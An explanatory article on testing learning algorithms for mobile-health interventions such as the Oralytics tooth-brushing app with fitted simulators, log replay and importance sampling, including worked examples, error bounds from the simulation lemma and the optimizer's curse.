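# Simulators built from historical data: when offline evaluation of learning policies misleads

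## What it means to test a learning policy on simulated users

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, software makes a series of decisions, records what follows each one, and adjusts how it acts next. The method has spread from games and robots to systems that act on people, such as apps that prompt exercise, tutoring programs and recommender systems. Designers often test these systems on simulated users first. They fit a statistical model to the records of an earlier study, and this model, called a fitted simulator, generates users, their circumstances and their responses to any sequence of actions. The designers run several versions of their system in the simulator and deploy the one with the best score. Whether that version is also the best one for real people depends largely on how the simulated users differ from them.

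### An app that sends reminders

Oralytics is a phone app for people at risk of dental disease. An hour before the user's usual morning and evening brushing times, it either sends an encouraging message or sends nothing, and sensors in an electric toothbrush record the brushing that follows. In *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) described how they designed the algorithm that makes this choice, using the field's standard vocabulary.

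The state is the information available when the decision is made: whether it is morning or evening, whether it is a weekday or a weekend, and how long the user brushed the day before. The action is to send or not to send. The reward is the number the designers want to be high, here the seconds of brushing that follow, capped at 180 so that over-brushing does not increase the reward (dentists recommend 120). A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in each state. For example, a policy could be to send in the evening if yesterday's brushing lasted under two minutes, or to decide by flipping a coin. A learning algorithm updates its policy as data arrive, once a week in Oralytics.

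The designers chose a contextual bandit, about the simplest kind of learner for this job. It estimates the reward that each action brings in each state and ignores how today's action affects tomorrow's state. A message today may well make the user less receptive tomorrow, but each person supplies only 140 noisy decisions over ten weeks, so Trella and colleagues expected a model of such delayed effects to be too inaccurate to help.

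Any learner of this kind has to balance acting on what the data already suggest against gathering more information, as Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, explain. Thompson sampling is one way to strike the balance. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) traces it to a 1933 proposal for allocating treatments in medical trials. The rule is to take each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far:

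P(take action *a* | history) = P(*a* has the highest expected reward | history)

Suppose the estimated effect of a message is 5 extra seconds of brushing, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds around that estimate. Under a normal distribution, the chance that the true effect is above zero is 69 per cent, so the algorithm sends the message with probability 0.69. If the estimate is still 5 seconds a month later but the standard deviation has fallen to 2.5, the chance is 98 per cent and the algorithm sends almost every time. The algorithm therefore explores less automatically as the uncertainty shrinks. The Oralytics designers limited this by keeping the probability between 0.35 and 0.75, so that the data would contain plenty of both actions for later analysis.

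### Why teams simulate first

An algorithm like this has many settings, such as which features describe the user, how aggressively the algorithm explores and how far ahead it plans (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026, *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment*). Another setting is how much to pool data across users. Full pooling uses several users' data to learn one shared policy, partial pooling uses it to learn separate but related policies, and no pooling learns each user's policy from that user's data alone.

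Real trials could compare the combinations, but very slowly. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the Oralytics trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and in which 79 people each took part for 70 days. In earlier design work, the same group had compared six candidate algorithms in four versions of a simulator, with 100 simulated trials for every pairing. Those 2,400 trials would have taken 2,000 years if run one after another at ten months each. HeartSteps, a long-running series of trials of walking suggestions, takes even longer per person. Xu and colleagues report six to twelve months for each participant and between 59 and 79 participants in a trial.

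In a registered clinical trial, the team also cannot correct the algorithm's design along the way. Trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health must register their design, including the algorithm, in advance. The algorithm keeps learning during the trial, but only by the procedure the team has set. If the team changes that procedure halfway, other scientists can no longer tell exactly which intervention the participants received, and cannot repeat it. Trella and colleagues borrow the phrase "one-way door" for such choices. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds the practical reason that adjusting these systems by hand during a deployment does not scale. So the team must make these decisions before the first participant enrols, when it has no data on the people it is about to treat.

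Poor settings can also burden participants with messages at the wrong moments, and some people respond by deleting the app. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, recommend simulation as a cheap way to try out and discard designs "without risking harm to individuals". These reasons for simulating are weaker for a website with millions of visitors, which can often compare two versions live.

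### Scoring a rule and scoring a learner

A fixed policy has a single value, which is the average reward if that policy made all the decisions. Off-policy evaluation estimates this value from data collected under a different policy, the behaviour policy. One common method reweights the logged rewards so that a decision counts for more if the fixed policy would have made it more often than the behaviour policy did. This works because the analyst can write down the fixed policy's probabilities for every logged state before starting.

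For a learning algorithm there is no such list to write down. Tang, Frujeri and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Data-Driven Offline Simulations for Online Reinforcement Learning*, define a learner as a function from a history to a policy, and the history only comes into being as the learner acts. If the first week's users happen to brush for a long time after messages, the algorithm sends more messages in the second week, and so collects plenty of data on messages and little on silence. With a different first week, the second would have gone differently as well. The score of the algorithm is therefore an average over whole histories:

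J = E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T]

Here R₁ to R_T are the rewards at successive decisions, and the expectation E is over both the users' variability and the algorithm's random choices. To estimate J, at every step an evaluator must supply an outcome for the action this run has just taken, given all its earlier actions.

Logs seldom contain the outcomes needed to evaluate a learning policy. With two options at each of 140 decisions, one user can receive any of 2¹⁴⁰ sequences of actions, or about 10⁴². ROBAS 2, the older study behind the first Oralytics simulator, followed 32 users for 28 days and sent no messages, so its log contains only one sequence, with no message at any of its 56 decisions. Pooling data across users also makes a policy harder to evaluate. The version of Oralytics used in the trial learned a single policy from all participants' data, so the messages one participant received in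 the eighth week depended on how others had brushed before then. The evaluator therefore has to simulate an entire trial, with people joining a few at a time.

A fitted simulator avoids the problem of missing sequences because it generates a next outcome for any action. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles* that it can run any candidate algorithm from start to finish, however complicated. But the model introduces bias, which Tang and colleagues warn can be hard to measure.

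Simulation also lets designers compute regret, the reward lost relative to always following the best available policy. Nobody can observe regret in a real deployment because nobody knows the best policy. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, a survey by Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), discusses this limitation. Designers know the simulator's rules, so they can calculate regret there, but only against the best policy for the simulated users.

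### Variation between users and within them

Suppose three people each brush once a day for four days, with no messages. The figures are invented and in seconds.

| User | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 110 | 130 | 130 | 110 | 120 | 100 |
| Ben | 0 | 120 | 120 | 0 | 60 | 3,600 |
| Carla | 90 | 70 | 90 | 110 | 90 | 200 |

Between-user variance is the variance of the users' averages. The averages 120, 60 and 90 are 30, 30 and 0 seconds from their mean, so the between-user variance is (900 + 900 + 0) / 3 = 600. Within-user variance is the average of the users' own variances, (100 + 3,600 + 200) / 3 = 1,300. The two add up to 1,900, the variance of all twelve figures.

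A simulator can match the total variance without reproducing the differences between users. If it gave every user an average of 90 seconds and a day-to-day variance of 1,900, it would match the overall mean and spread of the table, but its users would all have the same average brushing time. People who differ in how long they brush may or may not differ in the treatment effect, which is the difference that an action makes to a user's expected outcome compared with not taking it. Ana and Ben, for example, could each gain 6 seconds from a message. The designers therefore have to model the spread of treatment effects separately, and this spread matters most for whether users can share one policy.

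Within-user variance limits how fast an algorithm can learn. Ben's standard deviation is 60 seconds. After 70 decisions with a message and 70 without, which take the whole ten weeks, the estimate of his treatment effect has a standard error of 60 × √(2/70), or about 10 seconds, so his data alone are not enough to detect an effect of 6 seconds. If the simulator halves the standard deviation, the same precision takes a quarter of the decisions, and an algorithm that learns from each user separately looks much better than it will be in the field. The first model the Oralytics team fitted erred in this direction, with too little variance both between and within users.

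### How simulated and real users come to differ

The most obvious cause is a shortage of data. ROBAS 2 covered 32 people, and another 32 would have led to a somewhat different simulator. More data of the same kind shrinks this error, usually with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many users roughly halve it. Guo and colleagues study this error in isolation by assuming that the old data come from the same environment in which the algorithm will run. The error eventually vanishes under that assumption, but the remaining gaps are harder to close.

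A model can have the wrong form. A normal curve fitted to Ben's data, with a mean of 60 seconds and a standard deviation of 60, will mostly generate sessions of around a minute or two, including many of a length he never brushes for. About one session in six will have a negative length. Four years of Ben's data instead of four days would give much the same curve, with a more exact mean. Real brushing data look somewhat like Ben's. In about 40 per cent of the brushing windows in ROBAS 2, the user did not brush at all. A model can also misrepresent how users change over time. Gazi and colleagues note in their survey that many simulators generate the next state and reward from the current state and action alone. Such a simulator cannot represent a user who slowly tires of messages unless the state keeps count of them. More data will not correct a model's form, although it does make a misfit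 easier to spot and may let the team fit a richer model.

A new policy can also lead to situations that the behaviour policy never produced. Ghosh and colleagues describe how the algorithm's decisions change people's behaviour, which then becomes the data for its next decisions. An algorithm that comes to favour evening messages will create users who have received them for weeks. Whether more data would help depends on the behaviour policy. Another thousand users in ROBAS 2 would have added no data on responses to messages. The first HeartSteps trial was a micro-randomised trial, which randomises each participant's treatment repeatedly over time, and it delivered a suggestion with probability 0.6. More data from such a trial would gradually fill in the common situations. Long runs of suggestions would stay rare, since the probability of fourteen in a row is 0.6¹⁴, less than one in a thousand.

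Finally, the people or the period may change, which is called a distribution shift. Gazi and colleagues report that between the first and second versions of HeartSteps, the trials moved from Michigan to Seattle and from sedentary adults to people with high blood pressure, and the team had to replace the activity tracker because the old one was no longer available. Xu and colleagues later found that participants in Seattle walked most around midday, while walking among those in Southern California after the start of the pandemic peaked in the morning and again in the late afternoon. More data from Seattle would not have revealed the second pattern. Researchers still have a poor understanding of how well choosing algorithms from old data works under such shifts, according to the survey by Gazi and colleagues.

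A simulator can differ from reality and still help designers choose between candidate algorithms. For that purpose, as Guo and colleagues observe, it needs to rank the candidates correctly. If every simulated user brushes ten seconds too long whatever the algorithm does, all the candidates gain equally and their ranking doesn't change. Too little day-to-day noise can be worse, even when the average brushing time is exactly right, because it makes algorithms that rely on one user's data or settle early on one action look better than they are.

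## Choosing between replay, reweighting and a fitted simulator

Instead of fitting a simulator, a team with data from an earlier study can reweight the logged outcomes to represent a different policy. It can also replay the log, giving a learning algorithm only the recorded outcomes of actions that match its own choices. Both methods use only outcomes from real people, but they discard much of the log, and a small study with many decisions per person may have no usable data left.

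### Reweighting logged outcomes

The standard form of reweighting is importance sampling. Suppose the log holds the trajectories of n users, that is, their sequences of states, actions and rewards. The estimated value of a policy π is

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ, where wᵢ = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

Here Gᵢ is user i's total reward, π_b is the behaviour policy, and the product runs over that user's decisions. If π sends a message with probability 0.75 and the behaviour policy sent one with probability 0.5, a logged message contributes a factor of 1.5 and a logged silence a factor of 0.5. The estimate is right on average if the analyst knows the behaviour policy's probabilities and every action that π might take had some chance of appearing in the log.

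Reweighting can give poor estimates over many decisions because the weights multiply. Suppose a policy prescribes a fixed sequence of ten actions, and a coin flip decided each action in the log. A logged trajectory matches the sequence with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Matching trajectories get a weight of 1,024 and all others get a weight of zero. In a trial of 79 people, there is a 93 per cent chance that nobody matches, and the estimate is then zero seconds of brushing. If one person does match, the estimate is about 13 times that person's total. These errors would cancel over many repetitions of the trial, but the team runs only one. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point more generally, noting that importance sampling is unbiased but typically has high variance over long horizons.

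If actions affect only the next reward, as a contextual bandit assumes, the analyst can limit the loss by weighting each decision separately, and half of the decisions match. The analyst can also start from a model's predictions and use the reweighted log only to correct the model's errors. In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Li extended this approach from bandits to sequences of decisions and showed that it stays unbiased and can have much lower variance.

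### How well offline estimates pick a policy

*NeoRL* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2021) tested whether estimates from logged data are good enough for choosing between policies. Its benchmark was built to resemble the logs of working systems, in which operators mostly repeat their usual actions. The team trained hundreds of policies per task, ranked them using only logged data, and then ran them in the original environment to find their true values. They ranked the policies with fitted Q evaluation, which uses the log to predict the total reward after each state and action if the policy is followed from then on.

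On nine tasks with a simulated walking robot, the correlation between the estimated and true ranks was about zero. On a scale from 0 for the worst candidate to 1 for the best, the top-ranked policy scored 0.09 on average, while a policy picked at random would have scored 0.43.

For the final version of the benchmark (2022), Qin, Zhang and colleagues widened the test to 52 tasks, including industrial control, stock trading and sales promotion. They also added weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n to reduce the variance. When they chose each method's settings by true performance, the best learning method had an average rank of 2.19 among ten contenders. When they chose by offline estimates, its rank worsened to 4.35 with fitted Q evaluation and 4.60 with importance sampling. Plain imitation of the logged actions did better, at 3.33 and 3.77. They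 found that both estimators sometimes gave very poor policies high scores. Picking the highest estimate favours these mistakes, so a selection can be worse than random.

These logs are a hard case because they contain so little besides habitual actions. Offline estimates are better when the logs contain real randomisation, at least if the effects are large. In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) generated 60,000 randomly assigned messages under rules they had set. Sending each user the right one of five messages, rather than one at random, raised the response rate by 100 per cent, and the doubly robust estimate of that gain was 104 per cent. Real effects are usually smaller. On about 10,000 real records from a fashion retailer, where the policy's true click rate was 0.42 per cent, the reweighting methods gave intervals about 0.8 percentage points wide. These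 intervals contained the true rate, but they would also have contained the rate of almost any plausible rival policy.

### Why reweighting does not extend to learners

All of these estimates are for fixed policies. A learning algorithm's policy depends on its whole history, so the analyst would have to treat the entire log as one trajectory. If the algorithm pools data across users, a trial of 79 people with 140 decisions each becomes a single trajectory of 11,060 decisions, whose weight is a product of 11,060 ratios. Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, considered the variance of this approach unusable even for runs of a few hundred steps.

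The analyst could instead give the algorithm reweighted rewards while it learns, which the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) sets as an exercise. With K equally likely actions, reweighting changes the range of rewards from 0 to 1 to 0 to K, so the student has to alter the algorithm to handle the wider range. The test then evaluates the altered algorithm rather than the one the team would deploy.

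Training the algorithm on 70 per cent of the log and scoring the resulting policy on the rest does not help either. As Mandel and colleagues point out, the algorithm would have collected different data if it had been making the decisions. Lee and colleagues show that such a score can also miss differences in early performance. They compared two reward signals that pointed to the same best messages, one available after every message and the other after only one in ten. Trained on the complete log, the bandit found the best policy with either signal. When it learned step by step, the frequent signal led by 50 percentage points in the early stages, where people in a ten-week trial spend much of their time.

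### Replaying the log to a bandit

An evaluator can run a learner step by step by using logged events in place of a live environment. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) introduced this method for contextual bandits. The evaluator shows the algorithm the state from the next logged event. If the algorithm picks the logged action, it receives the recorded reward and learns from it. Otherwise, the evaluator skips the event without updating the algorithm. Li and colleagues proved that the resulting estimate is unbiased, and it agreed well with live tests on Yahoo's front page.

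If the logged actions were chosen uniformly at random from K options, replay keeps about 1/K of the events. Websites often log enough events to make this workable. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) uses replay on a public retail log and counts only the kept events as time steps, up to 2,000. If an algorithm chooses among 80 products, keeping 2,000 events requires about 160,000 logged ones.

Skipping events also distorts time. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) shows that replay is like running the algorithm in a world that changes K times faster, where K is the number of actions to choose from. With 20 news articles, a change in readers' interests that took 10,000 visits passes in about 500 accepted events. This penalises algorithms that need more data before they do well, so replay can rank algorithms wrongly when interests change,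 even if it is unbiased when they are stable. The paper suggests this penalty as the likely reason that an algorithm that ignored all information about the reader won a news recommendation contest scored by replay.

### Replay when actions affect what happens next

If an action also affects the next state, the evaluator can't just move on to the next event in the log, because the simulated user may now be in a different state from the one recorded there. The queue-based method of Mandel and colleagues sorts the log into one queue for each combination of state and action. When the algorithm takes an action, the evaluator removes a record from the matching queue and returns its reward and next state. The run ends when the matching queue is empty. The method works even when the behaviour policy's probabilities are unknown, as with doctors' past decisions.

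If those probabilities are known, per-state rejection sampling can use the data better. Tang and colleagues build on this method, which also comes from Mandel and colleagues. The evaluator keeps one queue per state and draws a record together with its action a. It accepts the record with probability

π(a | s) / (M · π_b(a | s))

where π is now the learner's current policy and M is the largest value of π/π_b over the actions in that state. Suppose the log contains messages with probability 0.6, as in the first HeartSteps trial, and the algorithm currently wants to send with probability 0.75. The ratios are 1.25 for a message and 0.625 for silence, so M is 1.25. The evaluator accepts every logged message and half of the silences. It keeps 80 per cent of the records, and 75 per cent of those are messages, as the algorithm wanted. An algorithm that always sends would keep only 60 per cent. Algorithms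 that randomise, such as Thompson sampling with limits on its probabilities, are therefore cheaper to replay.

Both methods assume that the next outcome depends only on the current state and action, which is a strong assumption about people. A simulated user's history can continue with a record from any real user who was once in the same state, so one of Ben's missed sessions might be followed by one of Carla's sessions. Unless the state identifies the person, every simulated user combines records from different real users, and much of the variance between users disappears, as Xu and colleagues found with the HeartSteps data.

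Mandel and colleagues also offer a method that accepts or rejects each person's whole history, which avoids the patchwork. It needs no assumption about states, but the chance of accepting a history shrinks with every decision in it. With the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.75 above, it would accept about one in 37 trillion histories of 140 decisions. Even short histories use up a lot of data. Mandel and colleagues had records from 11,550 players of a fractions game. With four decisions per player and a learner that randomised a good deal, whole-history replay lasted for 261 episodes on average and per-state replay for 174.

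The stopping rule also introduces a bias. Runs that reach rarely logged states end early, so the remaining runs are not typical. If common states also bring higher rewards, the average over the remaining runs is too high. Mandel and colleagues describe a variant without this bias, but it often accepted hardly any episodes. The practical remedy is to report results only for run lengths that most runs reach.

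### How long a replay lasts and how accurate it is

Tang and colleagues propose judging such simulations on efficiency and fidelity. They measure efficiency by the number of steps a simulation can run before it runs out of data, and fidelity by the root-mean-square error between an algorithm's learning curve in simulation and its learning curve in the real environment.

The test used an artificial task in which an agent crosses a grid of 25 cells. The agent saw only exact coordinates, which practically never repeat, so a separate queue for each observation would have run out almost at once. A neural network trained on a million logged moves therefore grouped the coordinates into hidden states, and the queues were built from those states.

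| Version of replay | Median length (epochs of 5,000 steps) | Error of the learning curve |
|---|---|---|
| True grid cells | 17 | 0.173 |
| Learned hidden states | 16 | 0.203 |
| Matches state, ignores action probabilities | 50 | 1.148 |
| Matches action probabilities, ignores state | 50 | 1.221 |
| Ignores both | 50 | 1.514 |

The crude versions ran for the full 50 epochs and were badly wrong, so a simulation's length doesn't show that it is accurate. The learned states came close to the true cells even though the network had merged some non-adjacent cells, which made simulated agents jump across the grid. Tang and colleagues warn that a matching learning curve is necessary but not sufficient for an accurate simulation. The task is also easy for the method because moves on the grid are deterministic and there are only 25 cells, whereas nobody knows a comparably short list of states for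 a person deciding whether to brush.

### Borrowing from similar situations

Nearest-neighbour replay doesn't need an exact match. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *No More Pesky Hyperparameters*, use it to tune the settings of algorithms that will go on learning after deployment. When the algorithm takes an action, the evaluator looks up the most similar logged situations with similar actions and returns what followed one of them. It can reuse records, so the simulation can run for thousands of steps, and it only returns states from the log, so it doesn't drift into impossible ones. Unlike exact-match replay, however, it is biased, because similar situations can lead to different outcomes. If an action has no close match, the designers have to decide whether to assume a bad outcome or a good one. Zhao and colleagues expect the method to work best for settings that matter mainly early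 in learning.

A later test on real data gives some support to nearest-neighbour models. Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, used a week of sensor readings from a Canadian water treatment plant to choose learning rates for an algorithm that predicts the sensors. The nearest-neighbour models generally ranked the learning rates correctly, while simulations from two neural networks tended to collapse after 50 to 100 steps. But the algorithm never acted on the plant, so the test doesn't show how well the method reproduces responses to actions.

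### What a fitted simulator adds

Unlike replay, a fitted simulator never runs out of data. According to the survey by Gazi and colleagues, most of the small literature on choosing learning algorithms from old data uses fitted simulators. Where the log lacks relevant data, the simulator generates outcomes from its modeling assumptions, and these look the same as outcomes supported by the log.

Mandel and colleagues compared a fitted model with per-state replay on a small artificial problem with 100 logged decisions. The fitted model was fairly accurate at first, but later made the algorithm appear to learn much faster than it really did. Per-state replay stopped when its data ran out. The model was simple and had very little data, but more data do not always help. In a standard artificial test by Lee and colleagues, a model of the outcomes gave the narrowest interval of all the methods and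 the largest error, and the error did not shrink as the log grew from 500 to 50,000 records. On the retailer's clicks, the model's interval ran from 0.438 to 0.474 per cent and missed the true rate of 0.42 per cent. Lee and colleagues blame the form of the model and thin data on some actions, and think a richer model could do better. There are some mathematical results on how far errors in a model can carry over into a simulated score.

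For the first version of Oralytics, the team had to fit a simulator and bring in the effect of messages from outside the ROBAS 2 data. ROBAS 2 had no messages, so importance sampling would have divided by zero and any replay would have stopped at the first message. A log from a micro-randomised trial leaves more options, and a team can also combine them, for example by replaying the first few decisions to check whether the fitted simulator reproduces early learning accurately.

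| Data and task | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy, few decisions per person, known action probabilities | Importance sampling, preferably doubly robust | Variance multiplies with each decision |
| Contextual bandit, many randomised events, stable conditions | Simple replay | Keeps about 1/K of events and speeds up change |
| Learner, few recurring states, known action probabilities | Per-state rejection sampling | Stops at rare states and mixes users |
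| Learner, few recurring states, unknown action probabilities | Queue-based replay | The same, and usually stops sooner |
| Learner, very short histories from thousands of people, no agreed state | Whole-history rejection sampling | Acceptance collapses as histories lengthen |
| Learner, long detailed logs in which similar situations recur | Nearest-neighbour replay | Bias where the neighbours are not really alike |
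| Learner, few people, many decisions each, or actions missing from the log | Fitted simulator | Assumptions fill the gaps, with no signal of where |

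## Working out how wrong a simulated score can be

A fitted simulator that is slightly wrong about each decision can be badly wrong about a ten-week total, because each simulated day starts where the previous one ended and carries its errors forward. The simulation lemma bounds the total error for a fixed policy. It doesn't cover the further error from picking the candidate policy with the highest score, which makes that policy look better than it is.

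### From errors in single steps to an error in the score

The standard version of the lemma discounts later rewards, so a reward t decisions ahead counts gᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount g is between 0 and 1. If every reward is between 0 and R, a policy's value (its expected discounted total reward) is at most R + gR + g²R + … = R/(1 − g).

Suppose that for every state and action, the simulator's expected reward is within e_r of the real one, and its next-state probabilities are within e_p of the real ones in L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences). For example, if a user has a 60 per cent chance of brushing tonight and the simulator gives 62.5 per cent, the probabilities of brushing and not brushing are each off by 0.025, so the L1 distance is 0.05.

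Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out the proof. The value of a state is the reward expected there plus the discounted value of whatever state follows:

V(s) = r(s) + g Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The same equation holds in the simulator, with r̂, P̂ and V̂. Subtracting the simulated equation from the real one, then adding and subtracting g Σ P̂(s′|s) V(s′), gives

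V(s) − V̂(s) = [r(s) − r̂(s)] + g Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V(s′) + g Σ P̂(s′|s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

Let D be the largest gap between V and V̂ in any state. The rewards differ by at most e_r. The final sum is an average of gaps no larger than D, so with the discount it adds at most gD.

The sum in the middle is the effect of sending users to the wrong next states. V lies between 0 and R/(1 − g). Subtracting the midpoint, R/(2(1 − g)), from every V(s′) leaves this sum unchanged, because the differences between the two sets of probabilities add up to zero. After the subtraction, no value is further than R/(2(1 − g)) from zero, so this part is at most g e_p R/(2(1 − g)). Together:

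D ≤ e_r + g e_p R/(2(1 − g)) + gD

Moving gD to the left and dividing by 1 − g gives the lemma:

D ≤ e_r/(1 − g) + g e_p R/(2(1 − g)²)

If g = 0.9, R = 1, e_r = 0.01 and e_p = 0.05, values range from 0 to 10. The reward part is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 and the transition part is 0.9 × 0.05/(2 × 0.01) = 2.25, so the simulated value could be wrong by up to 2.35. Nearly all of this comes from misplacing 2.5 per cent of the probability at each step, since a wrong next state affects everything that follows. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the transition part grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − g).

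A learning algorithm is a fixed rule for turning the history so far into action probabilities, so it is also a fixed policy if the state includes that whole history. But the simulator then has to be within e_r and e_p of reality after every possible history, which is a much stronger requirement.

### Why the bound is often loose

An error of 2.35 out of 10 would swamp the differences between most candidates, and the bound soon becomes useless over longer horizons. With g = 0.99 and the same one-step errors, it is 248.5 on a scale of 100. Lobel and Parr explain that the proof allows the simulator to misplace a fresh 2.5 per cent of the probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. Their improved bound, for R = 1, avoids this:

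D ≤ 1/(1 − g) − (1 − e_r)/(1 − g(1 − e_p/2))

It gives 1.92 instead of 2.35, and 71.5 instead of 248.5.

No smaller bound can hold in general, because Lobel and Parr constructed a case that reaches this one exactly. A real user earns a reward of 1 at every decision. The simulated user earns 0.99 and has a 2.5 per cent chance at each decision of moving permanently to a state with no reward. This is like a simulator in which users sometimes delete an app that no real user deletes. Over the 140 decisions of Oralytics, without discounting, the simulated user's expected total would be about 102 below the real user's total of 140.

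Most errors do less damage than the bound allows. The transition part of the lemma assumes that the values of the best and worst states differ by the whole range of 10. If yesterday's brushing has little influence on later brushing, being in the wrong state changes the value only slightly. If the values of all states lie within 1 of each other, the transition part falls from 2.25 to 0.225, and the whole bound falls to about 0.33. The proof also works with V̂ in the middle sum, so a team can calculate this range from its own simulator.

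The bound can also make a simulated score look more reliable than it is if a team puts in the wrong errors. Both e_r and e_p are maxima over all states and actions, as the version of the lemma in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states explicitly, but a team normally has an average error on logged data. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, warn that a model can be 99 per cent accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly.

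A coverage constant, κ, connects a simulator's error on the log to its error under a new policy. If no combination of state and action occurs more than κ times as often under the policy as in the log, the simulator's average error under that policy is at most κ times its average error on the log. In the first HeartSteps trial, which sent suggestions with probability 0.6, a policy that always sends a suggestion would take that action only 1.7 times as often. But if the state also recorded whether the last fourteen decisions all brought a suggestion, the policy would spend nearly all its time in a state that makes up less than a thousandth of the log, and κ would exceed 1,000.

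### Why the winner looks too good

Suppose ten candidates are equally good, and each simulated score has an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the ten is on average 1.54 too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The average excess is 0.56 with two candidates and 1.27 with six, the number the Oralytics team compared. If the errors had a standard deviation of 5 seconds of brushing, the highest of six scores would be about 6 seconds too high on average.

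The winning candidate's score is, on average, either too high or right, even if the errors aren't normally distributed. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a two-line proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The winner scores at least as high as the truly best candidate, whose score is right on average, and the winner's true value is no higher than that candidate's.

When all candidates are equally good, the only harm is disappointment, but the team may choose an inferior one if they differ. If the true values of three candidates are one standard deviation apart, the best one wins 73 per cent of the time, and the winner's score is on average 0.54 standard deviations too high. With a spacing of two standard deviations, the figures are 92 per cent and 0.21. The original article gave the two excesses as 0.22 and 0.05. Smith and Winkler corrected them in 2007, so summaries based on the original article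 understate the problem.

More simulation reduces only part of the error in a score. Running 100 simulated trials instead of one cuts the run-to-run noise to a tenth. He and Song explain in *Introductory Tutorial* that the error from fitting the simulator to limited data remains even with unlimited runs. Their example is choosing how many customers a queue should have room for, from 5 to 11. More room brings in more paying customers but also longer, costlier waits. With the true arrival rate and service time, room for six earns the most. Somewhat different estimates of those two numbers make another size look best, and repeating the simulation only makes the team more certain of that wrong answer.

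The usual correction is to choose a policy on one part of the data and score it on another, so that errors that favored the policy when it was chosen don't also raise its final score. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) points out that this corrects the score but doesn't help find a better policy. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) explains that refitting only the outcome model on separate data leaves the problem in place if the policy is still chosen using the data that score it. A team with a fitted simulator could fit one model to half the users to choose a policy, and a second model to the other half to score it. With ROBAS 2, each model would have data from 16 people, and any mistake in the models' shared form would affect both the choice and the score.

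Smith and Winkler instead recommend moving each score towards what the team expected beforehand. If the candidates' true values vary as much as the errors do, a candidate that scores 10 seconds above expectation has its score adjusted to 5 seconds above. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from. The objection is fair before a first deployment, when nobody has yet compared the simulator's scores with real ones.

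### Errors that all candidates share

The figure of 1.54 is too high for candidates scored in the same simulator, because their errors are not independent. Smith and Winkler describe two equally good candidates whose scores are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75 per cent of the time, so the winner's score is usually too high. If the errors are always identical, both scores are too high half the time and too low the other half. The winner's score is then right on average, and the error cannot change the ranking.

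Shared data influences all the scores jointly, which Song calls the common-input-data effect in *Input-output uncertainty comparisons for optimization via simulation*. If the errors are normal and every pair has correlation ρ, the winner's excess is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. With ten candidates and a correlation of 0.9, the excess falls from 1.54 to 0.49, and the standard deviation of the difference between two scores falls from 1.41 to 0.45.

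*Nonparametric Robust Comparison of Solutions under Input Uncertainty* (Gonzalez-Hodar, Milz and Song, 2025) uses these differences to report all the candidates that the data can't separate from the best. It considers every statistically plausible reweighting of the original records, and drops a candidate only if some rival still beats it under the weights that most favour the candidate over that rival. The method assumes that the simulator would pick the right winner if its input distributions were exact, so it accounts for a shortage of data but not for faulty rules about how users respond.

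Simulator errors are dangerous when they affect candidates differently. Suppose a simulator overstates the effect of a message by 3 seconds. Under the Oralytics limits, this error adds an average of 2.25 seconds per decision to the score of a candidate that sends as often as it can, with probability 0.75, but only 1.05 seconds to the score of one that sends as rarely as it can, with probability 0.35. The first candidate would score 1.2 seconds higher per decision even if the two were equally good. Comparing candidates on several simulators can reveal when a ranking depends on such an assumption.

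### How optimisation finds a simulator's errors

Training a policy inside the simulator is a much stronger form of optimisation than choosing among six algorithms, because it amounts to choosing among a huge number of policies. If the Oralytics state records yesterday's brushing only as over or under two minutes, its three facts give eight possible states, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for when to send a message.

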